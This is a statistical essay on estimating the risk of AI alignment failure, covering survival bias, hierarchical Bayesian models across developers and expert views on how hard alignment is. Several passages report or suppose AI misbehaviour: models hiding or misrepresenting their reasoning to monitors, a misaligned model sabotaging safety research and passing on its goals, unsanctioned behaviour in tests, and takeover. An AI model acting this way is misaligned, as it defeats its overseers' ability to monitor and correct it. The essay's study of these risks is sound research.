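If the failure is human extinction, nobody can observe one in the record. Suppose the true risk of extinction were 10% a year. The chance of surviving 250 years would be less than one in 200 billion, but any survivors would use Laplace's rule to put the annual risk at 0.4%. Their record of 250 safe years would look the same as in a world with no risk. Some people conclude that survival is no evidence of safety, and that we should correct our estimates upwards.

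Survival is evidence of safety. Imagine 1,000 planets, half of them free of risk and half with a 50% chance of extinction over some period. Civilisations survive on all 500 safe planets and about 250 dangerous ones, so about two thirds of the survivors were on safe planets. Ordinary updating gives the same answer, since a credence of ½ in being on a safe planet should rise to ⅔ after survival. Survivors on the dangerous planets will be too optimistic, but survivors will be right on average.

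The dispute is harder to settle if the danger is a shared unknown. Suppose a single fact about technology makes either all 1,000 planets safe or all of them dangerous. There will almost certainly be survivors in both cases, on about 1,000 planets if they are safe and about 500 if they are dangerous. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. If we count only observers who have reached the end of the period, all of them have survived in either case, so your survival is no evidence and your credence that the planets are safe stays at ½. Under the rival self-indication assumption, your existence favours possibilities with more observers in your position. The safe case has twice as many, so its odds are 2 to 1, which gives the ordinary answer of ⅔.

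A simpler argument supports ordinary updating when we live through the years ourselves. Someone with a credence of ½ today can bet that the world is safe, with the bet called off if humanity doesn't survive the period. The fair price for a bet that pays $1 is about 67 cents, since they give a probability of ½ to a safe world and ¼ to a dangerous world that survives anyway. If they survive and then return to a credence of ½, they will sell the bet for 50 cents and lose 17 cents, whether the world is safe or dangerous. This gives them a reason to treat the coming years of AI development as ordinary evidence. It is less clear what to do with safe centuries from before we were born, because nobody now alive had a credence about them in advance.

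The problem is also smaller for disasters that leave most people alive. If a nuclear war would kill one person in ten, nine tenths of the potential observers would survive to record it, so a record without such wars is nearly as informative as it appears.

### Years or a single transition

Writers on extinction risk distinguish state risks from step risks. A state risk recurs every year for as long as a situation lasts. Nuclear war is one, since the weapons remain and new crises arise each year. A step risk comes from passing through a change, such as the first time an AI system becomes powerful enough to take control from people.

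Thorstad cites Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. If every century carried that risk independently, the total risk would be 31% over two centuries and 84% over ten. But most of Ord's estimate comes from AI, which is largely a step risk. If the AI transition happens this century and goes well, that part of the risk is over, and applying it to later centuries would count the same risk many times. If the transition slips to the next century, the risk moves with it and doesn't necessarily grow.

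A safe year is therefore evidence about a state risk such as nuclear war, because a war could have happened that year. It provides little evidence about the risk of a step that nobody has yet taken. Similarly, a person who has lived safely beside a minefield for ten years has learned nothing about crossing it. Each additional year with nuclear weapons adds another chance of war, but an additional year before a dangerous transition can be used to prepare for it.

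One participant in the SketchyBot discussion, whose job was keeping computer systems running, suggested that most of the risk comes when someone first switches a system on, as with new software. Another proposed estimating the probability that a system ever becomes dangerous, since people have better intuitions about that than about a risk per second. SketchyBot's inventor replied that the risk per second still matters, because some systems might be safe to run for a month but not for a century, and if most of the danger lies far in the future, there is time to prepare.

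AI development may also involve several transitions, one for each major increase in capability. Each generation of systems is then a trial, and n in a/(a + b + n) is the number of generations. Five years with a single new generation would count as one trial.

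## Hierarchical models for developers that differ

If all developers share one failure rate θ, a failure at one company raises the estimated risk equally for every company. This is hard to believe when companies use different methods and take different amounts of care. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, scored 41 models on how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. The scores ran from 0.09 for Mistral-Large to 0.98 or 0.99 for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Capability doesn't account for the gaps, because safety scores still ran from 0.45 to 0.99 among models above a certain capability score, and models of similar capability differed between organisations.

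A hierarchical model is a compromise between assuming one failure rate for all developers and treating their rates as unrelated. Each developer has its own failure rate, and all the rates come from a common, uncertain distribution. Because the developers all face the same alignment problem, a failure at one should change our estimates for the others, which it would not do if we treated the rates as unrelated.

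### Exchangeable attempts within each developer

Trials are partially exchangeable if they are exchangeable within groups but not between them. Bernardo and Smith give the example of several laboratories that measure the same property of one substance, each with its own procedure. Most people would accept that the order of measurements within a laboratory carries no information, but fewer would accept that measurements from different laboratories are interchangeable. For AI developers, the groups are the companies and the trials are their attempts to build a system that reliably does what they intend.

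De Finetti's theorem extends to this case. Suppose there are m developers, and developer j has made nⱼ attempts, of which kⱼ failed. If the attempts could go on forever and we can reorder each developer's attempts separately, the probability of all the outcomes, in their particular order, is

∫ ∏ⱼ θⱼ^(kⱼ) (1 − θⱼ)^(nⱼ − kⱼ) dQ(θ₁, …, θₘ).

The symbol ∏ⱼ means that we multiply the expression after it over all the developers, and Q is a joint distribution over their failure rates. The condition about separate reordering is necessary. Suppose company B relabels and releases every system that company A builds. Each company's record is exchangeable by itself, but each of B's attempts has the same outcome as A's corresponding attempt, so we can't reorder A's record unless we reorder B's in the same way.

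The theorem doesn't determine the shape of Q. If the rates are independent under Q, A's record is no evidence about B. If they are certain to be equal, the model reduces to a single θ. Bernardo and Smith also mention intermediate cases, in which someone might be sure that one rate is lower than the other, as when one component is a known improvement on an older one, or might give some probability to the two rates being equal.

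### Three levels: world, developer and attempt

To get from Q to a hierarchical model, we need a second judgement of symmetry, this time about the developers. If we know nothing that distinguishes them before we see their records, we should be willing to swap the names attached to θ₁, …, θₘ, which makes the rates exchangeable too. If we can also imagine an endless supply of similar developers, de Finetti's theorem applies to the rates, which then behave like independent draws from an unknown distribution.

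The model therefore has three levels. At the top is the world, w, which determines how failure rates vary among developers. Below it, each developer's rate θⱼ is a draw from that world's distribution, which has density f_w. At the bottom, each of the developer's attempts fails with probability θⱼ, independently of the others for anyone who knows θⱼ. The probability of all the outcomes is

∑_w P(w) ∏ⱼ ∫₀¹ θⱼ^(kⱼ) (1 − θⱼ)^(nⱼ − kⱼ) f_w(θⱼ) dθⱼ.

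In any one possible world, the probability of a developer's record is its probability at each failure rate, averaged over the distribution of rates among developers in that world. Multiplying these probabilities across developers gives the probability of all their records in that world. The overall probability of the records is the average of these products across worlds, weighted by how probable each world is.

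People justify such models sometimes by saying that the groups are similar and sometimes by pointing to a symmetry in their own beliefs. Saunders, in *Am I Allowed a Hierarchy?*, asks whether any state of the world could make a hierarchical model the wrong choice. Going by the derivation above, the symmetry justifies the model. The developers can differ as much as we like, because f_w can be as wide as we like. But we can't use the model as it stands if we already know which of them are careful.

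We can still use a hierarchical model when we know how the developers differ. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) suggests including that knowledge in the model, typically as a group-level predictor. For example, we could let a developer's expected failure rate depend on the share of its staff who work on safety, and judge the developers exchangeable given that share.

### One failure or one success at developer A

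Suppose alignment is hard with probability ¼ and easy otherwise. If it is hard, developers' failure rates follow Beta(4, 4), which has a mean of 50% and puts 93% of developers between 20% and 80%. If it is easy, they follow Beta(1, 49), which has a mean of 2% and puts fewer than one developer in 100 above 10%. These figures are illustrative, since people disagree widely about how hard alignment is.

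Before anyone has tried, every developer's first attempt fails with probability

¼ × 0.5 + ¾ × 0.02 = 14%.

Developer A now makes an attempt, and it fails. The hard world contributed 12.5 of those 14 percentage points, so our credence in a hard world rises from 25% to 12.5/14, or 89.3%. We also learn about A itself. Its failure rate now follows Beta(5, 4) if the world is hard, with a mean of 5/9, and Beta(2, 49) if it is easy, with a mean of 2/51. The probability that A's next attempt fails is therefore

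0.893 × 5/9 + 0.107 × 2/51 = 50.0%.

Developer B hasn't tried yet, so its distribution within each world is unchanged. Only the weights of the worlds have moved, and its first attempt fails with probability

0.893 × 0.5 + 0.107 × 0.02 = 44.9%.

If A's attempt succeeds instead, the credence in a hard world falls to 12.5/86, or 14.5%. A's next attempt then fails with probability 0.145 × 4/9 + 0.855 × 1/51, or 8.1%. B's first attempt fails with probability 0.145 × 0.5 + 0.855 × 0.02, or 9.0%. The table also includes a longer record.

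| A's record | Credence in a hard world | A's next attempt fails | B's first attempt fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attempts | 25% | 14% | 14% |
| One failure | 89.3% | 50.0% | 44.9% |
| One success | 14.5% | 8.1% | 9.0% |
| Ten successes | 0.6% | 1.8% | 2.3% |

A's record always changes the estimate for A more than the estimate for B, because it is evidence about both the world and A, and only the evidence about the world applies to B. In this example, most of the evidence applies to B. Two attempts by different developers have a correlation of 0.36, which comes entirely from the difference between the worlds. Two attempts by the same developer have a correlation of 0.42, and the additional 0.06 comes from the differences between developers within a world.

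News about one company can therefore outweigh another company's own good record. Suppose company B has succeeded in all five of its attempts and no other company has tried. The probability that B's next attempt fails is 2.6%. If company A then tries for the first time and fails, that probability rises to 13%.

The distribution of safe attempts among developers also matters. Ten successes at A lower the credence in a hard world to 0.6%, but one success at each of ten developers would lower it to 0.04%. A's ten successes could mean that A is an unusually careful developer in a hard world. Ten developers drawn from a hard world would be much less likely to all succeed on their first attempts.

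### Partial pooling

Within each world, the estimate for a developer is a weighted average of the developer's own record and the mean for all developers. In the hard world, after k failures in n attempts, it is

(4 + k)/(8 + n) = [8/(8 + n)] × 50% + [n/(8 + n)] × k/n.

A developer with four failures in five attempts gets an estimated failure rate of 62%, and one with 80 failures in 100 gets 78%, although both failed 80% of the time. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because each group's estimate moves towards the common average, and moves further when the group has less data. Complete pooling would give every developer the same estimate, and no pooling would give each its own observed failure rate.

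*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) gives a famous example from baseball. It predicts how well 18 players would hit over the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 times at bat. A player's batting average is the proportion of those times that he got a hit, and the overall average was .265. If all 18 had been equally good, luck alone would have given their averages a standard deviation of about .066. The actual standard deviation was .070, so most of the differences between their averages were probably luck.

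The method moves each player's average about four fifths of the way towards .265. *Baseball Batting Average Shrinkage Estimates* (huynhnguyen, 2016) lists figures from the original data, in which the six players with the best starts had averaged .348. Partial pooling predicts .283 for them over the rest of the season, and they averaged .281. Over all 18 players, the total squared error of the pooled estimates is less than a third of that of the raw averages.

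But pooling did badly for the best of them. Roberto Clemente started at .400 and hit .346 for the rest of the season, while the pooled estimate was .294, about as far off as .400. Swarthmore College, which hosts a copy of the data, notes that the players were chosen to include Clemente as a presumed outlier. Anyone who knew his reputation had no reason to judge him exchangeable with the other 17. Similarly, if we have good independent evidence that a developer is unusually careful or careless, we shouldn't pull its estimate towards the average of the rest.

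### Too few developers to measure the spread

The amount of pooling depends on how much the groups differ. The 18 baseball players provided some evidence of this, but a handful of AI developers would provide very little. The spread of rates within a world affects the probability of the results only if some developer makes more than one attempt, so we can't learn about it from one attempt each. Under Beta(4, 4), Beta(40, 40) or any other distribution with a mean of 50%, each developer's first attempt in a hard world fails with probability 50%, independently of the others.

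It then matters a great deal for that developer. The table repeats the earlier example with three spreads for the hard world. In every row, the risk before any attempt is 14%, and B's risk after A's first attempt is 44.9% if A failed and 9.0% if A succeeded.

| Failure rates in a hard world | A's next attempt fails, after one failure | A's next attempt fails, after one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
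| Beta(40, 40), developers nearly alike | 45.6% | 8.9% |
| Beta(4, 4) | 50.0% | 8.1% |
| Beta(0.4, 0.4), developers very different | 69.9% | 4.9% |

The estimated risk for each developer depends on how much we assume developers differ. Suppose five developers have made ten attempts each. One has failed three times, another once and the other three never. One analyst thinks developers are much alike and uses Beta(10, 90) for their failure rates, while another thinks they vary widely and uses Beta(0.5, 4.5). Both distributions have a mean of 10%. The analysts put the risk of the next attempt at 12% and 23% respectively for the developer with three failures, and at 9% and 3% for a developer with none. The first analyst therefore sees little difference between the best and worst developers, while the second thinks the worst is seven times as risky as the best.

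The 50 outcomes do little to show which analyst is right. They are 1.9 times as probable under the second analyst's distribution as under the first's, so someone who began by thinking both equally likely to be right would still give the first a 35% chance. With 50 developers whose records were in the same proportions, the ratio would be about 580 to 1. More attempts by the original five would eventually reveal each developer's own rate, but we would still have only five draws from the distribution of rates. With five draws from a normal distribution, even if we know their values exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the distribution's standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the sample standard deviation.

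Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows the same problem in a standard data set on coaching for the SAT, an American college admission test. The model estimates how much the effect of coaching varies between eight schools. With a flat prior on this spread, the data from all eight mostly support values below 20 points. With data from only three of the schools, the results allow implausibly large spreads, so the model pools the schools less than it should. With one or two groups, a flat prior doesn't produce a valid probability distribution. Gelman recommends starting with a flat prior unless there are fewer than about five groups. He also points out that the data can never rule out a spread of zero.

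With so few groups, we have to supply information about the spread ourselves, and statisticians disagree about how. For the three schools, Gelman uses a prior that makes very large spreads unlikely. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a later post on his blog, says that he and his colleagues have moved away from flat priors and now favour a half-normal distribution with scale 1, which tails off faster.

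Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they combine a few small trials of a treatment for a rare disease. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) warns that the choice of prior matters, particularly when there are few studies, and *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) finds no consensus on how to choose it. Medical researchers can look up how much results varied in earlier sets of trials. We can't do that for AI developers, but we can try several priors on the spread and report how much the answers differ. For the ¼ credence in a hard world, we can likewise only try different values, because every developer works in the same world.

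### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

AI evaluations produce much more data than AI development does, and the data fall into groups because a model answers many questions on each of several subjects. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing such data with hierarchical models. They argue that evaluators too often report one average score without saying how uncertain it is. For example, if a safety policy requires action once a model gets 25% of a test right, it makes little sense to treat a score of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous.

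In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated success rate was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most were about reasoning. The hierarchical model treats the two subjects as groups and puts overall performance about halfway between the two rates.

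The spread between groups is a problem here too, because there are only two groups. Luettgau and colleagues chose a prior under which the two subjects, coding and reasoning, should differ by only a few tenths in log-odds (the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate), but the actual difference was about 1.8. The prior barely affected the estimates because there were thousands of questions, but with ten questions per subject it would have pulled the two estimates close together. The framework is meant partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where some of the stability of its estimates will come from the prior.

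These figures measure how often one finished AI system answers certain test questions correctly. In the three-level model of AI risk, all 8,025 answers come from a single trial. They provide a lot of information about that system's abilities but almost none about how failure rates vary between developers or worlds.

Another demonstration shows that a large number of observations can be misleading. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, usually ten times per task, which gave 11,650 results. Most tasks had a success rate close to 0 or 1. A statistical model in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, fitted the results better than one without this extra variation. If repeated runs of a task have a correlation of 0.9, ten runs give about as much information about the average success rate as 1.1 runs on separate tasks.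 Repeating the same safety test would similarly give little information about situations that the test doesn't cover.

A later paper, *DEPART* (2026), applies similar methods to data whose groups overlap. It compares how well models perform in different languages, and every model takes every benchmark in every language. The analysis estimates how much of the variation comes from the language itself and how much from its combination with a particular model or benchmark. AI developers' attempts also fall into overlapping groups, since we could group them by company, safety technique or generation of systems, and two companies may use the same technique.

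The choice of structure can change the conclusions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares six language models and finds that accounting for the questions they share can change which ranking differences we should believe, but only with the right structure, which the paper's first attempt lacked. With enough data, we can test a structure by how well it predicts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) examines whether language models help beginners with five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted one statistical model that treated the tasks separately and another that partially pooled them, and chose the pooled model by checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. We can't run this check for developers until they have records to leave out.

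Another way to handle an uncertain prior is to use a range of priors and report the range of answers they give. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines this idea with partial pooling across related subjects. For developers, this might give a range such as 46% to 70% for A's next attempt after a failure, instead of 50.0%. A range would be less convenient than a single figure, but it would show how much the answer depends on the assumed spread.

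The evaluations closest to the alignment problem measure what models do without authorisation. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 environments and used Bayesian models to estimate how 12 features of the environment affected unsanctioned behaviour. Six features were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals, and six were not. The two kinds contributed about equally. The researchers did not find that strategic features mattered more in more capable models, but they did find some evidence of growing sensitivity to conflicts between goals. Because the researchers chose the environments, the results are better evidence of what affects the likelihood of such behaviour than of how often it will happen in real use.

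## What the unknown stands for and how to put probabilities on it

The calculations so far have treated the failure rate θ as a number that exists in the world, like the bias of a bent coin. De Finetti denied that there is any such number. In the preface to his 1974 textbook, quoted in the blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he wrote that probability does not exist and compared belief in objective probability to belief in phlogiston, fairies and witches. Estimating θ for AI developers therefore requires knowing what θ stands for and what would count as evidence about it.

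### Three readings of the failure rate

In de Finetti's view, only credences exist, and the failure rate and its mixing distribution are by-products of using his theorem to rewrite a person's exchangeable credences. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) adds that for de Finetti, exchangeability expresses what a person knows and is not a physical property of the trials. He rejected only the idea that probability is a property of the world, and Costa, in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, warns against taking the slogan as a denial of probability altogether. According to *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, de Finetti even accepted the "objective" definitions of probability as useful auxiliary devices.

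Realists think θ can be a physical chance. A radium-227 atom has a 50% chance of decaying within 42 seconds, and it would have that chance even if nobody had ever thought about radium. Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, illustrates a problem for this view by imagining that God creates a world with truly random coin tosses. God turns a dial to set the chance of heads, and then separately chooses how every toss lands. Any setting between 0 and 1 is compatible with any series of results, so it is unclear why 500 heads in 1,000 tosses should make us confident that the dial is near one half. Scientists reason like this all the time, but a realist has to accept the link between chances and results as a basic rule that nothing explains. De Finetti doesn't need such a rule, because the way to update θ follows from exchangeable credences about the results.

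Another problem with his view is that, taken strictly, it implies that radium has no half-life. Schwarz proposes a milder version, on which people can believe and assert things about chances as long as these beliefs fit their credences about outcomes. This still lets us say that radium's half-life would be the same if our beliefs were different. The theorem does not refute realism about chance either. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, an online essay defending de Finetti, argues that we can do all our usual statistical reasoning without physical chances. In the comments, one of its writers agrees that this does not rule out physical chances, and that some versions of quantum mechanics treat chance as fundamental.

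On a third reading, an ordinary fact that we don't know fixes θ. This reading fits a company's AI project better, because it is hard to believe in a physical chance that the project will fail, whatever we think about radium. Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk (2007), in *'Plausibilities of plausibilities'*, call such facts circumstances, and illustrate them with a coin that one of four people has tossed. Cecily is a magician who always gets heads. Algernon would have swapped in a double-headed coin. Gwendolen has no special skill, and we know nothing about Jack. We would give heads a probability of 1 if we learned that Cecily or Algernon had tossed the coin, and ½ if we learned that Gwendolen or Jack had. So "θ = 1" is just a label for "Cecily or Algernon tossed the coin", which doesn't mention probability. A mixing distribution is then a set of credences in ordinary statements like this one.

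Jack's case also shows how specific these statements have to be. For the single toss in the example, it makes no difference whether Jack or Gwendolen is tossing. But suppose there are two tosses, and we think Jack has a 50% probability of tossing fairly, a 25% probability of always producing heads and a 25% probability of always producing tails. He then gets two heads with probability 3/8, compared with 1/4 for Gwendolen. Even if we know that Jack is tossing, his first result is evidence about his second, so we have to divide "Jack" into the different things he might be doing. "Alignment is hard" is also too broad if it leaves open whether a popular training method works. For someone who knew only that alignment was hard, the risks from two developers who rely on that method would still be dependent.

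All three readings lead to the same calculations, but the third suggests more places to look for evidence. Hintikka (1970), in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, notes that de Finetti himself distinguished a biased coin from an urn of unknown composition, because the urn's contents are "an objective fact which can be directly verified". We can open the urn as well as draw balls from it. If a fact about alignment fixes θ, researchers can likewise study that fact directly, for example by investigating how training shapes a model's goals, without waiting to see which developers fail.

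### An alternating sequence and its reshufflings

Schwarz also doubts that rational credences are exchangeable. In the blog post *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, he imagines a coin whose first 20 tosses land HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. Most of us would expect heads next. The series THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT also has ten heads and ten tails, but it has no obvious pattern, and the next toss could just as well be heads or tails. Under exchangeability, the two series must have the same probability, and they must still have the same probability if we add a head to the end of each. The probability of heads on toss 21 is therefore the same after either series, so anyone who would bet differently in the two cases does not have exchangeable credences.

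A very slight suspicion is enough to cause this. Suppose we give one-in-a-million credence to the hypothesis that the coin will alternate forever, starting with heads, and otherwise use Laplace's prior, under which every bias is equally likely. Laplace's prior gives the series of 20 alternating tosses a probability of about one in 3.9 million, and the alternation hypothesis gives it a probability of 1. After seeing that series, our credence in alternation is about 80%, and the probability of heads on the next toss is about 90%. After the irregular series, the probability of heads is exactly 50%.

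As a repair, Schwarz suggests that we give some credence to each of a finite list of patterned sequences that we take seriously. The rest of our credence can then be a mixture of IID models. Strictly speaking, the rest isn't exchangeable either, because we have removed the patterned sequences and kept their reshufflings. This doesn't change the probabilities, because any particular endless sequence has probability zero under an IID model with a bias between 0 and 1. A reasonable person is then undecided between several patterns and a range of failure rates. Schwarz would also allow for processes in which each result depends on the one before, as with the sticky coin.

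For the developers, the patterns "nobody ever fails" and "everybody always fails" correspond to failure rates of θ = 0 and θ = 1. If the mixing distribution puts weight on either rate, the matching pattern already has positive probability. We should count each case either as a pattern or as a failure rate, but not as both.

In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz tries a different defence, based on the limits of human minds. Fifty tosses have about 1.1 quadrillion possible results, and nobody can store a separate probability for each. A Beta distribution needs only two easily updated numbers. If the brain does something similar, our credences will be roughly exchangeable whether or not ideal rationality requires it. This may well explain why people reason as if there were chances. But someone assessing a risk wants to know when the shortcut will mislead them, and the list of patterns is more useful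 for that.

Wagenmakers and colleagues describe de Finetti's theorem as a solution to David Hume's problem of induction, which asks why the future should resemble the past. Schwarz's example shows that the theorem's premise already contains much of the answer, because people who judge every reordering equally probable have already decided that they can learn only from how often each result occurred in past tosses. This assumption is fairly natural for five companies that build their systems at about the same time, since company names have no order in which a pattern could appear, but it is harder to defend for successive generations of AI systems.

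### From difficulty to a mixing distribution

If alignment difficulty fixes θ, we can build a mixing distribution by assigning each level of difficulty a credence and a failure rate. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, the safety techniques of the time, such as training models on human feedback, are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic didn't say how probable it thought each scenario was.

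In the same year, Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, drew a graph that compares the difficulty of alignment to that of well-known projects. Alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo programme, or settling P vs. NP, a famous question in theoretical computer science. The graph shows three distributions over this scale, one of them representing Anthropic's view. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands the scale into ten levels, based on which technique would be enough. At level 2, human feedback is enough. At level 6, developers also need tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. At level 9, they have to abandon deep learning, and at level 10, alignment is impossible.

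Olah's curves show how credence is spread over levels of difficulty, so they are almost mixing distributions. But the ten levels only rank the possibilities, and a description like "as hard as the Apollo programme" doesn't give a failure rate, so we have to supply the values of θ ourselves. We invented the credences and failure rates below to show the method.

| Scenario | Credence | Failure rate θ | Credence after one failure | Credence after one success |
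| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | 50% | 0.01 | 5% | 55% |
| Intermediate | 45% | 0.1 | 45% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | 5% | 1 | 50% | 0% |

Each developer's risk is the average of θ:

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 10%,

as in the five-developer example. The correlation between two developers is about 0.5. The probability that at least one of the five fails is 26%, and the probability that all of them fail is 5%, nearly all of which comes from the pessimistic scenario. If one developer fails, the risk for the next rises to 55%, and if one succeeds, it falls to 5%. The credence in the intermediate scenario stays at 45% in both cases because its failure rate equals the average.

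The zero in the last column applies only if the developer really did succeed with a very advanced system, because, as Anthropic warned, pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until such systems exist.

### Effort also affects the failure rate

A careless engineer can fail to build a working steam engine, so θ depends on developers' effort and competence as well as on difficulty. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the plan with the most effort and 75% when there is almost none. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that the 7% requires political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety work. These figures are for the overall risk of takeover, not for the failure of one developer, but effort changes Greenblatt's estimate by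 a factor of about ten.

We can include effort by giving each scenario one θ for careful developers and another for careless ones. Suppose the table above describes a careful developer, and a careless one has failure rates of 0.05, 0.5 and 1 in the three scenarios. The careless developer's overall risk is then 30%, compared with 10% for the careful one. Nine tenths of the difference comes from the intermediate scenario, because effort matters little in the optimistic scenario, where almost everyone succeeds, or in the pessimistic one, where nobody does. Anthropic likewise expected its safety research to have the most impact in intermediate scenarios.

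Effort can be a shared unknown too. If competition forces all five developers to hurry, their failure rates will rise together, even if they use entirely different techniques. People also decide how hard to try based partly on how difficult they think the problem is, so widespread optimism could increase θ by making everyone less careful.

Alarm can also increase the risk. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, imagines that a frightening incident leads governments to try to ban research into powerful AI. Funding disappears, but somebody eventually builds a powerful system anyway, and by then the methods for controlling it are out of date. Unlike a coin's bias, θ for AI developers can depend on what people believe about it, so a credence about θ has to include a forecast of how people will react to the risk.

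### How hard people in the field think alignment is

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thought the language models of late 2025 were mostly well aligned. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argued that alignment could easily turn out to be as hard as the Apollo programme, because the evidence so far hardly distinguished this from easier possibilities. People could still read through what a model had done and see whether anything was wrong, and models with bad intentions usually revealed them by writing down their plans. We would expect to see such models whether alignment was as hard as Apollo or only as hard as building a steam engine. The difference would only show later, when models did work too complex for people to check, hid their motives better, or were trained on long tasks that rewarded acquiring money and influence.

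The first stage of training teaches a model to predict text. Hubinger once put the probability that this stage alone would produce a coherent misaligned model at 5–10%, but he lowered it to 1–5% after much larger models showed no sign of such misalignment. So evidence can change credences about difficulty, provided the rival hypotheses make different predictions.

In the comments, one reader replied that alignment was much easier than people had expected, because developers could fail many times and learn from their mistakes, as engineers do when a bridge falls. New models are expensive and improve gradually, so no single one would suddenly be able to take over. Each aligned model could also help align the next, which would be only slightly more intelligent. Hubinger agreed that this was the main plan and had a reasonable chance of working. But he pointed out that if developers used a misaligned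 model to design its successor, it could sabotage the safety research and pass on its goals without having to seize power itself.

How much retrying helps depends on why the attempts fail. Suppose a developer can make three attempts, each with a 50% chance of failure. If the attempts are independent, all three fail 12.5% of the time. Now suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, with 5% of attempts failing, or hard, with 95% failing. Each attempt still has a 50% chance of failure, but all three fail 43% of the time. Retrying therefore protects less against a problem that nobody knows how to solve than against bad luck. It also helps only if the developer notices the failures and survives them.

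Some of the evidence that Hubinger thought would distinguish hard worlds from easy ones may since have appeared. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that unreleased models at both companies had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead.

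This evidence counts mainly against the optimistic scenario. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the probability of seeing such models by now was 5% in the optimistic scenario, 50% in the intermediate and 80% in the pessimistic. The credences in the table would then change from 50%, 45% and 5% to about 9%, 78% and 14%, and each developer's risk would rise from 10% to 22%. Roughly speaking, the employees who think the problem is solvable believe we are in the intermediate scenario, and those who want to stop training believe we are in the pessimistic one. The report does less to settle that disagreement, because we would expect serious trouble in both scenarios. Its sources are also anonymous, and outsiders can't examine the models.

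Other specialists hold views between these. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He also stressed, in a remark quoted by Transformer, that it has not been solved yet and people have to keep doing the work. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is less confident. He said in a November 2026 interview, summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Those odds would mean a θ of at least 0.5 for a developer that relied on one current approach and found nothing better. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves. The five-developer example uses 10% to keep the arithmetic simple, not because these specialists agree on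 that figure.

### One world and no frequency

A weather forecaster who has said "30%" on hundreds of days can check whether it rained on 30% of them. We can't check a credence in the pessimistic scenario this way, because there is only one alignment problem.

Suppose Ann gives the three scenarios the credences in the table, 50%, 45% and 5%, while Ben gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. Ann puts each developer's risk at 10% and Ben at 35%. If alignment proves solvable, a result to which Ann gave a probability of 95% and Ben 70%, that favours Ann's credences by less than 1.4 to 1. If it proves unsolvable, that favours Ben's by 6 to 1. There will be only one result, and it may come too late to be useful.

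*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses this lack of evidence to argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers. Forecasters can defend an estimate with past cases, a theory or their own track record, but according to the essay, all three fail here. Insurers can look up the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of superintelligent AI. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones nobody has seen because the physics is well understood, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Without either, people's estimates differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among expert forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more.

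The essay argues that track records can't reveal who is right about very rare events. It compares a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing the perfect forecaster score higher.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that a risk is one in a million rather than one in a hundred. It matters less for a disagreement like Ann and Ben's. If an event had a 35% chance of happening at each opportunity, 20 opportunities would typically favour someone who says 35% over someone who says 10% by about 90 to 1. But Ann and Ben have no series of comparable events, so no scoring rule could help them.

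### How the description affects the number

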